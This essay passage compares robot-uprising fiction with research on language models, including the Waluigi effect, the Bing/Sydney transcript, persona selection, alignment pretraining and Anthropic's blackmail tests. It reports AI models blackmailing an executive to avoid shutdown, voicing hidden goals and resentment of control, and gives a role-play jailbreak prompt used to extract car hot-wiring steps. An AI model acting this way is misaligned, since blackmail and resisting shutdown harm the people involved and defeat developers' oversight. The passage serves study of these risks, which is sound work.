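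*Blade Runner* is the best case for the historical explanation. The Tyrell Corporation makes androids called replicants and sends them to work on distant planets. Fast Company's *Four films that reveal important lessons for human AI relationships* (2025) explains that the company gives them only four years to live, to guard against their developing emotions or independence. The safeguard backfires when Roy Batty leads a group of replicants to Earth to get more life from the man who designed him. Roy tells Deckard, who is hunting him, that living in fear is "what it is to be a slave". He clearly fits Dihal's argument, in a chapter quoted by Reviews in History, that uprising stories "reflect much older accounts of intelligent people being used as tools".

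Hegel would also see Roy's killing of Tyrell as a mistake. Tyrell has already explained that nobody can extend a replicant's life, so Roy gains nothing by killing him. Roy does better with Deckard, whom he pulls back from the edge of a roof. He spends his last minutes telling Deckard what he has seen, so that somebody hears it.

Colossus takes its work more seriously than its makers intended. It has no complaint about that work and is hard to mistake for a slave. In the film, Dr. Forbin designs the computer to control America's nuclear missiles and seals it inside a mountain to prevent tampering. Colossus soon discovers a Soviet counterpart and demands a link to it. When the two governments cut the link, the computers launch missiles until the governments restore it. Colossus then announces that it will end war, famine and disease and that people will obey it or die, and it tells Forbin that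 he will come to love it.

Skynet's motive depends on the film. The University of Adelaide's *The rise of the machines* (2023) summarizes *The Terminator* as an AI becoming self-aware and starting a war, and connects such films with Asimov's law that a robot must protect itself. In the first film, a soldier from the future says that Skynet saw all people as a threat. *Terminator 2* adds that Skynet attacked after its operators panicked at its self-awareness and tried to shut it down, which is almost exactly what Omohundro's argument about self-preservation predicts. Omohundro wrote seventeen years after *Terminator 2* and forty after *2001*, so the screenwriters were not illustrating his argument. They may have seen the problem themselves or just wanted a good reason for the machine to attack.

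The dates suggest that writers respond to real machines. In the collection by Osawa and colleagues, all 25 networked machines that serve as infrastructure, the type that includes Skynet, date from 1970, when computer networks were new, or later. But these machines averaged 0.82 for friendliness, almost as high as the human-like robots, so controlling the power supply doesn't seem to turn most fictional computers against people.

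### Servants with a reason to revolt who don't

Martha Wells's *All Systems Red*, the first of her Murderbot books, is a harder test. Its narrator is a security guard, part machine and part cloned tissue, which a company rents out to expeditions. It has guns in its arms and has secretly disabled the device that forced it to obey. It could kill its clients, as machines in uprising stories do, but it grudgingly keeps doing its job, watches television serials in its spare time, and saves its clients when somebody else tries to kill them.

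Murderbot has what James C. Scott called a hidden transcript, and the reader hears all of it. It finds people tiresome, dreads eye contact and privately calls itself Murderbot because it once took part in a massacre it can barely remember. One of the clients eventually discovers the name and the disabled device, and the clients decide to trust Murderbot anyway. The book is a problem for the historical explanation and for the view that capable servants are hard to control, since Murderbot has a grievance and the means to act on it but does not attack its clients. It is less of a problem for the idea that the plot comes from slaveholders' fears, because those fears depend on not knowing what the servant thinks. In *Klara and the Sun*, which the servant also narrates, the reader soon stops expecting an attack.

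The robot in *Robot & Frank* stays loyal to its owner even when that means losing its memory. Frank, a retired burglar whose own memory is failing, gets the robot from his son and at first can't stand it. Then he finds that it will help him plan burglaries, because a project is good for his health. When the police close in, the robot's memory could be used to convict him. The robot urges Frank to erase it and assures him that it is not a person, but Frank finds this difficult.

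Klara and Frank's robot both look after somebody, and that may matter more than how people treat them. *Imagining AI futures in mainstream cinema* (2026) examines nine films that each have at least 200,000 votes on the film site IMDb, and finds that the threat gives way to coexistence especially when the AI's work is care or management. Cave and Dihal pair uprising with dominance, which suggests something similar. However, writers probably give a machine missiles because they already plan to use them in the plot.

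In the video game *Detroit: Become Human*, the player decides whether the androids march peacefully or fight for their freedom. Their leader, Markus, starts out caring for an elderly painter who treats him almost as a son. After a family quarrel, the police shoot Markus, and he wakes up in a scrapyard and goes on to lead the city's androids. If they march, the result depends partly on public opinion, which the game tracks throughout, so they win their freedom by getting people to recognize them. The game also borrows heavily from the history of segregation, including by making androids ride at the back of the bus.

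Both versions of *Detroit* are full of conflict, so the need for conflict can't explain why anyone would choose the war. The game also shows how far sympathy has shifted toward the machines since reviewers argued over *R.U.R.* in 1922. Players of *Detroit* side with the androids whatever their own politics, because every playable character is an android.

### A friendly Japan and a fearful West?

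If revolt were mainly a Western idea, that would favour explanations rooted in Western history. A press release for the Royal Society's review *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018) contrasts the Terminator with Doraemon, a pudgy robot cat popular in Japan since about 1970. The review itself adds Astro Boy, the robot hero of Osamu Tezuka's 1952–68 comic, and says that Japanese fiction shows AI less often as a slave or servant and more often as a friend or tool.

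Three characters are not much evidence, and the Royal Society presents the comparison as a subject for future research. Friendly robots like Doraemon are also easy to find in Western fiction, including R2-D2 and the trash-collecting robot in *WALL-E*.

Tezuka himself wrote about robot revolts. In his comic *Metropolis* (1949), an artificial child named Michi learns the truth about its origins and leads enslaved robots against the city. In *Astro Boy*, a scientist builds the title character to replace a dead son, then sells him to a circus when the robot doesn't grow. Laws in his world require robots to serve people. In a story from the mid-1960s, a robot called the Blue Knight fights for a separate robot nation after people persecute robots, and Astro Boy joins the robots' side.

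Even Doraemon faces an uprising of sorts in the film *Nobita and the Steel Troops* (1986), when an army arrives from a planet of robots that have abolished slavery among themselves and now need human beings to do the work. Shinichi Hoshi's story "Bokko-chan" (1958), which the Japanese experts discussed with Osawa's team, is closer to Goethe's broom. A bar owner builds a beautiful robot hostess who can only echo what customers say to her. He drains the drinks they buy her and resells them. When a lovesick young man gives her poison, the owner serves it to the whole bar, and by morning everyone except the robot is dead.

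Surveys of attitudes don't support a simple contrast either. In 2007, Christoph Bartneck and colleagues reported on a survey of 467 people in seven countries about their negative feelings towards robots. Americans were the most positive and Mexicans the most negative, and the Japanese were less positive than the stereotype suggests. About half of the respondents belonged to online groups for owners and fans of Aibo, Sony's robot dog, so the sample wasn't typical of the countries surveyed.

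In "Does Japan Really Have Robot Mania?" (2009), Karl MacDorman, Sandosh Vasudevan and Chin-Chang Ho compared staff at an American and a Japanese university, using direct questions and a sorting test that measures how quickly people link one idea with another. The Japanese had much more experience of robots, but both groups linked pleasant words more readily with humans than with robots. Both also linked weapons more readily with robots, although the Americans, when asked directly, had said that people were more threatening. These results concern real robots, and people who enjoy films about killer robots may still be happy to have a robot at home.

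Japanese and Western fiction may still differ in emphasis. The collection by Osawa and colleagues could help test this, since it has about as many machines from Japan as from America, but the article gives friendliness scores by type of machine, not by country. A difference would also be hard to interpret, because both the historical explanation and Hegel's would predict fewer revolts in Japanese fiction if writers there treat robots as friends more often than as servants.

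Modern Japan is not an independent case either. A Tokyo theatre staged *R.U.R.* in 1924, before Tezuka was born, and later Japanese writers grew up with American films. The medieval tale of the discarded tools is better evidence that people can invent the plot without European influence.

### Which explanations survive

No single explanation fits both Roy Batty and Colossus. The explanation based on memories of forced labour fits the human-looking workers, but not Colossus or Skynet. Makers of these stories often point to the connection with forced labour themselves, from the word "robot" to the buses in *Detroit*. The explanation based on the difficulty of controlling a capable servant fits Colossus, Skynet and HAL, but not Radius.

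The two explanations can be combined, because they deal with different parts of a story. Writers draw on experience of human servants to imagine what a robot might resent, while the problem of control concerns what a powerful machine could do whether or not it resented anything. Roy has both a slave's grievance and a body that his makers built for combat. The need for drama can add to either explanation, and imitation probably explains much of the rest.

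Hegel is more useful for explaining how these revolts end, especially when a settlement replaces a massacre, as in the peaceful version of *Detroit*. The start of every revolt can be explained without him. Psychoanalysis is the weakest explanation, because none of the ten stories requires it and it is hard to think of a story that would rule it out.

A coded sample of stories could settle some of this. It would have to include servant machines whether or not they revolt, because stories of revolt alone cannot show what prevents one. *Who makes AI?* lists the 142 most influential films featuring AI from 1920 to 2020, which could be a starting point. But influential films are the ones people remember, and revolts may be overrepresented among them. A random sample of stories from complete runs of old magazines, in Japanese as well as English, would be better.

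For each story, readers would record how people treat the machine, how much power it has, whether anyone tries to switch it off, and whether it revolts, does some other harm or stays loyal. If the slavery version of the historical explanation is right, mistreated machines should revolt more often than well-treated ones with the same power. If the problem is control, even well-treated machines should revolt more often when they have more power or when someone tries to switch them off. A second set of stories, about human servants, would test the dramatic explanation. If plots simply need conflict, the servants should revolt about as often as the machines do.

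The sample would need to be fairly large. Suppose that 50 percent of mistreated machines revolt and 30 percent of the others do. With 100 stories in each group, the 20-point difference would have a margin of error of about 13 points, so chance would be an unlikely explanation. If half of the 142 films turned out to be about servants, and these divided evenly, each group would have only about 35. The margin would then be about 22 points, and chance could easily explain the difference.

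The readers who judge how the machines are treated should also see only the part of each story before any revolt, and different readers should judge the ending. Someone who already knows that the robots of *R.U.R.* will kill their makers is likely to find more cruelty in the first act than someone who doesn't.

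## The argument that language models learned obedience and rebellion as one character

Language models learn from whole stories, including their endings. If text about servile machines often goes on to describe a revolt, a model may learn obedience and rebellion as traits of the same character. Training a chatbot to be humble and obedient could then also make it more likely to rebel.

A language model trained on fiction gives almost any turn of events some probability, so it will always give some to a machine revolt. Testing the argument therefore requires a comparison. If the model has learned servility and revolt as parts of one character, it should give a later revolt a higher probability after a passage in which a machine is servile than after one in which the machine is just as helpful but not servile. If the two probabilities are equal, servility adds nothing to the risk, however many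 robot uprisings were in the training data.

A language model could learn obedience and rebellion together in two ways. It may give some probability to each of two characters, a sincere servant and a rebel pretending to be one, much as a slaveholder could not tell the loyal Sambo of stereotype from the rebellious Nat. Or it may play one character who serves sincerely and changes later, as HAL does. The best-known argument is about the first case, although only the second strictly involves a single character.

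### The Waluigi effect

This argument comes from Cleo Nardo's *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* (2023). Waluigi is the spiteful counterpart of Luigi in Nintendo's Mario games. Nardo claims that after developers train a model to have a desirable property, it becomes easier to get the exact opposite out of it. Servility would be one such property.

In Nardo's account, a language model continues a text as a weighted mixture of all the characters who might have written it so far. Each new line changes the weights, but no prompt reduces the mixture to a single character. Developers can therefore only make unwanted characters less likely, by writing text that those characters would be unlikely to produce.

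The post's example is a chatbot that hates croissants. To create it, somebody writes a dialogue in which Alice tells Bob that he hates croissants and would never eat one, and Bob agrees that they are terrible. Nardo suggests that a reader who found this on the first page of a novel would probably think that Bob lives under a tyranny, secretly loves croissants and will lead an uprising by the last chapter. The model was trained on such novels, so it also assigns some probability to a Bob who secretly loves croissants.

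The first of Nardo's three arguments for the effect is that people tend to write down rules where somebody is breaking them. A forum rule against discussing pink elephants makes a reader expect pink elephants, and a law against motorbike gangs suggests that there are gangs. This is plausible, but it is a stronger argument against long lists of prohibitions than against servility, because a machine that likes obeying would not need the list.

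Once a character has been described, describing its opposite takes little extra information. Nardo measures this by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something. Most of a character's description defines traits such as politeness or deceit, and very little specifies whether the character has them. Suppose turning a servant into its opposite takes five extra bits, and each bit halves the probability. The opposite is then 1/32 as probable as the servant, or about 3 percent. One commenter replied that the reversal can take more information than this when the description is a prompt. In a short prompt about the *Star Trek* captain Picard, the word "evil" made up between a fifth and a third of the information.

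It is also unclear what the opposite of a servile machine would be. Radius wants to be master, Jeeves gives notice, and Murderbot does its job but would rather be watching television. Each is the opposite of servile in some respect, but only Radius starts an uprising.

The last argument is that plots pair heroes with antagonists. In *101 Dalmatians*, Roger and Anita love dogs and want a family, so an experienced viewer can partly predict Cruella De Vil, who hates dogs and wants fur. But Cruella is a separate character, as Caliban is from Ariel in Shakespeare's *The Tempest*. The pairing is a reason to expect a villain somewhere in the story, but not to expect Roger to become one. In a conversation between a user and a chatbot, the villain could just as well be the user.

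Nardo argues that post-training cannot remove the pretenders. In the usual method, human raters score a model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A pretender who knows the raters are watching gives the answers they want and scores as well as a sincere servant. Nardo concludes that the method is "irreparably inadequate" and probably makes a catastrophe more likely.

Commenters pointed out that a character who only pretends to be obedient becomes less likely each time it slips during training, and that one who never slips gains nothing over the sincere servant. Removing openly hostile characters can still raise the pretender's share of the whole mixture, along with the servant's. That gives Nardo some support, but it doesn't make the chatbot as a whole more rebellious, because the hostile characters are gone. Another commenter thought the effect was misdescribed,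 and that people noticed meanness more because OpenAI had trained its chatbot ChatGPT to be nice, which made meanness harder to produce.

### Can the rebel turn back?

Nardo's boldest claim is that a model that has become the rebel does not go back to being obedient. A sincere servant would not call for rebellion, so one rebellious line rules out sincerity for good. Later polite lines don't restore it, because a rebel pretending to be obedient could write them too. Nardo therefore calls the rebel an "attractor", a state that a system enters and stays in, and expects any long enough conversation to end there.

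To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the model starts with 95 percent of the weight on a sincere servant and 5 percent on a pretender. On any line, the sincere servant has a 0.0001 chance of writing something rebellious, and the pretender has a 0.02 chance. When a rebellious line appears, Bayes' rule multiplies each character's weight by that character's chance of writing it. This gives 0.95 × 0.0001 = 0.000095 for the sincere servant and 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001 for the pretender. The pretender's share rises to 0.001 / 0.001095, or about 91 percent.

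But polite lines are also evidence. The sincere servant speaks 100 lines without a rebellious one about 99 percent of the time (0.9999<sup>100</sup>), while the pretender does so about 13 percent of the time (0.98<sup>100</sup>). After 100 polite lines, the pretender's share therefore falls from 5 percent to about 0.7 percent.

| What the model has read | Weight on the pretender |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 5% |
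| One rebellious line | about 91% |
| 100 polite lines | about 0.7% |
| 100 polite lines, then a rebellious one | about 59% |

The last row supports part of Nardo's claim, because one rebellious line undoes most of the effect of a hundred polite ones. But with these numbers, only about 5 percent of conversations contain a rebellious line in the first 100 lines, and in nearly a fifth of those the servant is sincere and has merely lost its temper. Several readers raised this objection, and Nardo conceded in the comments that the original argument was "sloppy".

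To repair the argument, Nardo said that training has already removed the pretenders who slip often. Those who remain almost never slip, so polite lines are hardly evidence against them. Suppose a pretender's chance of writing a rebellious line is only 0.0002. After 100 polite lines, the pretender's share is still about 5 percent. But a rebellious line is then only weak evidence for the pretender, because a sincere servant is half as likely to write one. It raises the pretender's share from 5 percent to less than 10.

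The theory can explain both the long survival and the sudden jump only if the pretender is almost perfectly obedient in ordinary conversation but rebels readily at a cue that would not move a sincere servant. Nardo suggests that each pretender has its own trigger phrase. Melville's Babo behaves like this, so a model could have learned such characters. But if pretenders are this obedient, no amount of good behaviour could count against the theory. Psychoanalytic critics had the same difficulty with Asimov's loyal robots.

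A better defence is that a model can process only a limited amount of text at once. Old polite lines drop out of that text, so the evidence for sincerity stops growing. If the model in the example could process only the last 100 lines, the pretender's share would never fall much below 0.7 percent, and a rebellious line would appear about once in 4,200 lines. Nardo accepted this version but admitted that a turn to rebellion was still not inevitable. A model can also get stuck in other ways, such as repeating the same word forever.

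Other commenters objected that fiction has plenty of characters who seem hostile and turn out to be kind. One mentioned Captain Renault, the cynical policeman in *Casablanca* who lets the hero go. Stories about servant machines have them too. Adam Link fights back before he gives up revenge, and Roy Batty saves Deckard after killing his own maker.

Suppose that 10 of the 95 points for sincere servants belong to such characters, who are gruff but loyal and have a 0.01 chance of writing something rebellious on any line. After one rebellious line, the pretender's share is about 48 percent instead of 91, and the gruff servant's share is also about 48 percent. Nardo replied that characters who only pretend to be bad probably have little weight, and that they would still deceive and give out forbidden information. That may be true of double agents, but a bad-tempered servant isn't deceiving anyone.

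Nardo devised a prompt for getting round ChatGPT's restrictions that provides a small test of this argument. It casts the chatbot as Chad McCool, a prisoner whom rebels have just freed from OpenAI's tyranny and urgently need to hot-wire a car. When a commenter tried it, the uprising plot got ChatGPT to begin explaining how, but in less than a paragraph it added that it could not condone breaking the law, even under tyranny. It refused the next forbidden request, although the story had continued. When another commenter described a similar return to good behaviour, Nardo asked how anyone could know that this was not a rebel pretending to behave.

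### Bing and its shadow self

Nardo's main evidence was the chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in February 2023, using technology from OpenAI. Nardo claimed that the chatbot often became rude or rebellious and never changed back. Its most famous conversation, with Kevin Roose, a columnist at the *New York Times*, lasted two hours. It told him that it wanted to be free, powerful and alive, as Radius might have. The transcript, reproduced with a commentary in *How to Understand Large Language Models through Improv* (McGregor, 2023), shows how the chatbot came to say this.

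At first the Bing chatbot acted obedient. When Roose asked how it felt about its rules, it wrote that it felt good about them. When he asked whether it wished it could change any, it answered that the Bing team were very smart and knew what was best for it. But it also said that it would like to be able to see images, starting with the Northern Lights, and that it felt sad and angry when people made harmful requests.

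Roose then brought up Carl Jung's idea of the shadow self and asked what the chatbot's was like. It summarized the idea and wrote that it did not think it had anything to repress, adding, "I'm just a chat mode." It then suggested that its shadow might be the part that wanted to see images, or that wished it could change its rules. Roose repeated these wishes, asked it to tap into the feeling and be "as unfiltered as possible", and said that he might be able to help. The chatbot first told him that "this is not the real me" and called what followed an experiment. It then wrote that it was tired of its rules, tired of the users and "tired of being controlled by the Bing team".

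Roose introduced a hidden self behind the obedient one, which is the step that turns a story about a servant into an uprising plot. The chatbot came up with most of that self's desires. Roose had not mentioned freedom or power, and the chatbot was the first to write about wanting to destroy things. In The Irish Times' *I’m deeply frightened by Bing’s artificial intelligence after testing it. Here’s why* (2023), a reprint of his own article, Roose admits that he pushed the chatbot out of its comfort zone and says his questions may have made unhinged answers more likely.

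Roose later supplied the rest of the plot. The chatbot made up some engineers it liked to chat with and said they hid their real names from it. Roose called this unfair and said they were probably scared that it would "become too powerful and betray them". The chatbot agreed in almost the same words. It added that the engineers had seen this happen with other AI systems, although as of February 2023 it had happened only in fiction.

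McGregor compares the chatbot to an actor in improvised comedy, who has to accept whatever a partner proposes and add to it. An actor who got Roose's questions might well have made the same speech without resenting anybody. McGregor also points to the instructions that Microsoft had given the chatbot, which Roose couldn't see. One was not to reveal its code name, Sydney, but Roose already knew the name and guessed it in his third message. Much later he asked the chatbot to share a secret, and it confessed that it was not Bing but Sydney, and that it was in love with him. The chatbot had turned a confidentiality rule into a secret identity, which fits Nardo's argument about rules better than the speech about freedom does.

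One passage is harder to attribute to Roose's prompting. He changed the subject and asked whether the chatbot was ready for its new responsibilities in a search engine that many people would rely on. It replied that it felt nothing about them, then that it did not care, and then, "I hate the new responsibilities I've been given." Roose had not suggested this, and it is the closest the transcript comes to a servant resenting its work. But the chatbot had spent several messages declaring its love for him, and it went straight on to write that it cared only about him, so the line may owe more to romances than to stories about robots.

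Other testers saw hostility that does not fit the rebel character. According to The Irish Times, the chatbot threatened some of them for trying to break its rules, whereas a rebel would have welcomed the attempt.

The transcript also contradicts the claim that the chatbot never turned back. After it accused Roose of being pushy and manipulative, he apologized, and it forgave him and asked to start over. Near the end, he asked it to switch to search mode and help him buy a rake, and it wrote several sensible paragraphs about handles and tines. It returned to the subject of love after Roose thanked it by the name Sydney and remarked that it seemed to want to talk about something else. This suggests that the second character was easy to bring back but not permanent.

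Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a review of the first week of testing, attributes the trouble to conversations of 15 or more questions, which could confuse the model, and to the model's tendency to copy the user's tone. Microsoft soon limited conversations to six turns. That limit would help whether the model had a latent rebellious character or a user had spent two hours steering it into rebellious replies, so it does not show which explanation is right.

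The Bing case shows that a model had learned the uprising plot well enough to apply it to itself when Roose asked about a hidden side, but it doesn't show that servility played a part. To test that, someone could put Roose's questions to two chatbots, one with instructions that make it servile and the other with instructions that make it a helpful colleague, and see whether the servile one talked about rebelling more often.

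### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, present the general idea more carefully and with better evidence. All three work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They argue that a chatbot's behaviour comes largely from the traits of the Assistant, the persona that post-training selects. To predict how a training example will affect the model, they say, a developer should ask what sort of character would give the answer in it, because training makes the Assistant more like that character, even in situations the example doesn't cover.

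This argument explains some odd results. When researchers trained a model to write insecure code for users who had not asked for it, the model also began to express a wish to harm humans. This wider change did not occur when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying, which teaches the child to be a bully, and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act.

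The explanation is appealing, but most of these results came before it. If the model trained on insecure code had merely become careless, the same theory could have explained that on the grounds that most people who write insecure code are careless. The theory will be more convincing when it predicts surprising results.

Stories about AI clearly supply some of the material. In one test, researchers wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, ending with words about not revealing "my secret goal of", and the model continued with "making paperclips". Nothing in its training would have rewarded an interest in paperclips, so it presumably took the goal from writing about AI takeovers, where Bostrom's paperclip maximizer is a standard example. As when Roose asked about a shadow self, people introduced the idea of a secret and the model supplied the details.

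Marks and colleagues come closest to the uprising plot when they discuss the welfare of AI systems. They reason that the Assistant may think it deserves moral consideration, because it has many human traits and humans generally think they deserve it. If the Assistant also believes people have mistreated it, for instance by forcing it to do "menial labor that it didn't consent to", the model may portray it as resentful. A resentful Assistant might sabotage its developer out of revenge. This could happen even if the Assistant isn't conscious, as long as the model predicts that a character in that position would be angry.

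Training the Assistant to deny that it has moral status might not help, because the model could infer that the Assistant is lying under pressure and so has what James C. Scott calls a hidden transcript. Marks and colleagues would rather have the model learn that the Assistant is genuinely comfortable with its work. They suggest adding stories about admirable AIs to the training text and avoiding uses of AI that no plausible character would accept.

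The warning in the persona selection model differs from Nardo's, although both end with a vengeful chatbot. Like Radius, Nardo's rebel doesn't need to be wronged first, and emphasizing its obedience only makes a reader more suspicious. In the persona selection model, the resentment comes from coercion, so a character who likes the work and could object to it, like Schwitzgebel's cafeteria cleaner with the motorcycle, should be fairly safe. If Nardo is right, training a chatbot to be content is at best useless, but Marks and colleagues recommend it, provided the contentment is believable.

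The passage on resentment describes a chain of possibilities and does not report that the outcome has occurred. It notes that Claude Opus 4.6 has not, in the authors' experience, expressed resentment towards Anthropic, though it has expressed discomfort with being a commercial product. That silence is some evidence that the resentment is absent, because these models express frustration and distress in other situations without anyone having trained them to, though a slaveholder who feared an uprising would find it sinister.

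It also matters which characters the Assistant resembles. Marks and colleagues cite a study of models' internal activity that places the Assistant near helpful human professionals, and the same pattern exists before post-training. Other work finds that the Assistant also draws on what the model has learned about chatbots and video-game characters. If the Assistant is mostly a consultant, the history of robots in fiction should matter less than the linked-character hypothesis assumes, because consultants are rarely associated with revolt.

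Marks and colleagues also describe a possibility closer to a single character with two phases. A model might be simulating a whole story in which the Assistant appears, and that story might be heading somewhere bad. Their example is the television series *Breaking Bad*, in which a chemistry teacher gradually becomes a drug lord. Such an Assistant would be sincerely helpful at first and have no plan to change. Examining its intentions would not reveal the coming revolt, because the revolt would come from the plot of the story. This version of the hypothesis best matches stories in which the servant's obedience is real while it lasts.

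They say they are unsure how much of a chatbot's behaviour the Assistant accounts for. At one extreme, the model only runs the simulation and has no aims of its own. At the other, the Assistant is a mask on something alien with its own goals, which people in the field call a shoggoth, after a monster in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction. In between, some simple mechanism might choose among characters to serve a purpose that none of them has, such as keeping users engaged.

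One experiment counts against the simplest version of the first view. Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was tossing a coin to decide the model's next task. Heads meant a question about dice, and tails meant helping to poison a city's water supply. The model completed the user's sentence with "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. Across many such pairs of tasks, the pretrained version typically split about evenly between heads and tails. Apparently, either the Assistant's preferences had influenced the user's side of the conversation, or the model had acquired preferences itself.

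Marks and colleagues think that much more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results, could produce goals that belong to no character. They had not noticed their account becoming less accurate during 2025, when such training grew substantially, but they think this could happen. A model with such goals could resist its developers for the reasons Omohundro gave, even if the Assistant it plays is content with its work.

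## Whether stories about AI change how language models behave

Researchers can test the influence of stories directly by pretraining the same model several times, changing only the text about AI in its training data, and comparing the results. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) was the first controlled study of this kind. Researchers at Anthropic instead investigated why models had blackmailed a fictional executive. Both studies show that text about AI affects models' behaviour, but they provide much less evidence on whether the uprising plot in particular causes misbehaviour.

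### Pretraining with different text about AI

Tice and colleagues used models that are small by current standards, with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Each was trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

The researchers trained one model on ordinary web text. For another, they filtered out documents about AI and unfriendly mentions of other intelligent non-humans. This removed about 9 percent of the pretraining text, including material about villains such as HAL 9000. They trained two more models on ordinary text plus a small share, about 1 percent, of documents they had other AI systems write. In one model's documents, an AI in a high-stakes situation does something bad, such as deceiving its developers, while in the other's, the AI considers doing so but decides against it. The documents imitated research papers, news articles, science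 fiction or film plots.

The researchers then gave each model thousands of questions with two possible answers. In one question, an AI designing its successor can either give it the goals that the developers specified or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values. The added documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The researchers generated no documents for another 1,503 questions, to see whether the effect would spread to them.

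The table shows how often each model picked the misaligned answer. The post-trained models also had an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Text about AI | Main questions | Held-out questions | Main, after post-training | Held-out, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% | 31% |
| Filtered out | 31% | 22% | 28% | 23% |
| Bad examples added throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% | 15% |
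| Good examples added throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
| Bad examples added only at the end | 74% | 68% | 43% | 38% |

The good examples helped by far the most, and the benefit extended to the held-out questions. They also worked much better than filtering, which removed almost everything about AI from the training text, good examples as well as bad.

The effect of the bad examples is harder to interpret. Adding them throughout training raised misaligned answers from 45 to 51 percent on the main questions and made no difference on the held-out ones. Random guessing would give 50 percent, so both the ordinary model and the one trained on bad examples were close to chance. The better evidence that bad examples do harm comes from a model given them only in a final billion tokens of extra training. It was trained on about a tenth as many, yet it chose the misaligned answer about three-quarters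 of the time.

After post-training, the model trained on bad examples throughout pretraining now gave fewer misaligned answers than the model trained on ordinary text, 21 percent compared with 34 percent. This is not what we would expect if stories of treacherous machines simply made models treacherous. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to find and remove. But the model given its bad examples at the end stayed worse than the ordinary one, so the timing seems to matter, and nobody has a good explanation of why.

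Some of these results may be due to chance, because the researchers could not afford to repeat each training run, and two runs on the same text can turn out differently. Their post-training also left out reinforcement learning, which large developers now use heavily. And choosing between two written answers is very different from doing something harmful with a company's email.

The study has little to do with fiction in particular. The filter removed news and technical writing about AI along with the novels, so the improvement from filtering cannot be attributed to the removal of fiction alone. When the researchers added good examples in the form of fiction alone, the results were disappointing. One collection consisted of old novels rewritten to include a kindly AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with a cheerful and steadfast artificial companion, and it helped much less than the purpose-written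 documents. This may be because a novel spends most of its words on other things and presumably never shows its AI character deciding whether to deceive its developers.

### The blackmail tests

In Anthropic's best-known test, described in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026), an AI system monitors email at an invented company called Summit Bridge. It discovers that an executive, Kyle Johnson, is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96 percent of runs.

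*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account. In a typical piece of reasoning it reproduces, the model has the goal of serving American interests and objects that "my decommissioning would end my ability to do so". It calls blackmail an ethical grey area and decides that the stakes are high. It expresses no resentment of Kyle or of its work. Its motive is to keep running so that it can pursue its goal, as Omohundro predicted of a chess-playing robot, and this is much closer to HAL's motive than to Radius's.

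Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for the blackmail. Anthropic's training in good behaviour might have rewarded it by accident. Training in other skills, such as coding, might have had bad side effects. Or the safety training might have had a gap, so that in an unfamiliar situation the model reverted to what it had learned in pretraining. They think the gap was mostly responsible. Nearly all the safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of conversations in which the model could only talk, whereas in the test it could act on its own and send messages.

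In their view, the model treats the test as "the beginning of a dramatic story" and continues it as such stories usually continue. This is plausible because the affair turns up in the inbox just before a shutdown, plainly for the model to use. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment-science team saying the purpose was "to have something to describe to policymakers", with results visceral enough to stay with them. The model may have responded to the test as the gripping story the researchers wanted.

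Researchers tested this idea by changing the AI's name. In a related scenario, where the model could sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario was not called Claude. Safety training had apparently tied good behaviour partly to the name, and under another name the model drew more on other AI characters. The model still misbehaved fairly often when the AI was called Claude, so the name explains only part of the behaviour.

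The researchers also tried to change the model's expectations of AI characters. They took a model that had only been pretrained and trained it on 14 million tokens of fiction about AIs that follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. They then gave it a small amount of ordinary chat training. The stories were not about blackmail, but they significantly reduced misbehaviour in the tests. With a larger collection that combined stories with documents about the constitution, the rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 percent.

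About 12,000 more stories showed an AI with good "mental health", which sets boundaries, manages self-criticism and stays calm in difficult conversations. Adding these to the other documents cut misbehaviour further, by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues are unsure whether the psychology mattered or whether any stories about a kind AI would have had the same effect. Unlike the rewritten novels that Tice and colleagues used, these stories explained what the AI was thinking and why it acted as it did. That may be why they worked better, though the models were also different.

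Some other kinds of training were more efficient than stories. Training Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations reduced its misbehaviour rate from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3 percent. Three million tokens of conversations in which the model advised people on their ethical dilemmas worked as well as a much larger set of temptation scenarios. The model evidently improved more from explaining what was right than from copying good conduct.

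### Did stories about evil AI cause the blackmail?

Anthropic went further in public and blamed "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". *Anthropic's focus on hyperstition*, a critical post, objects that the research is only vaguely related to this claim. Hyperstition is the idea that writing about misaligned AI helps to bring it into existence. The criticism is partly fair. Good stories reduced the blackmail, which shows that changing a model's expectations of AI characters is possible and helps, but not that bad stories about AI caused the blackmail.

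The model could have learned blackmail from stories about people, in which characters have used love letters against each other for centuries. Changing the AI's name does not settle this, since the character was still an AI under every name. A better comparison would replace the AI with a human employee who is about to lose a job and ask the model what the employee does next. If the employee blackmailed Kyle as often as the AI did, stories about AI would not be needed to explain the result.

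Stories about people can affect the Assistant. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about one person helping another with everyday problems. In 100 of the stories, the person being helped becomes insulting, and the helper responds with subtly harmful advice in the same friendly tone. The trained model gave harmful advice in 16 percent of conversations where a user insulted it and in none where the user stayed polite. A version trained only on harmless stories gave harmful advice in 0.9 percent of the conversations with insults.

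This is the closest experiment so far to a servant with a grievance, and it contains no machines. Like Babo in *Benito Cereno*, the helper hides its hostility behind good manners, but it becomes hostile only when somebody is rude.

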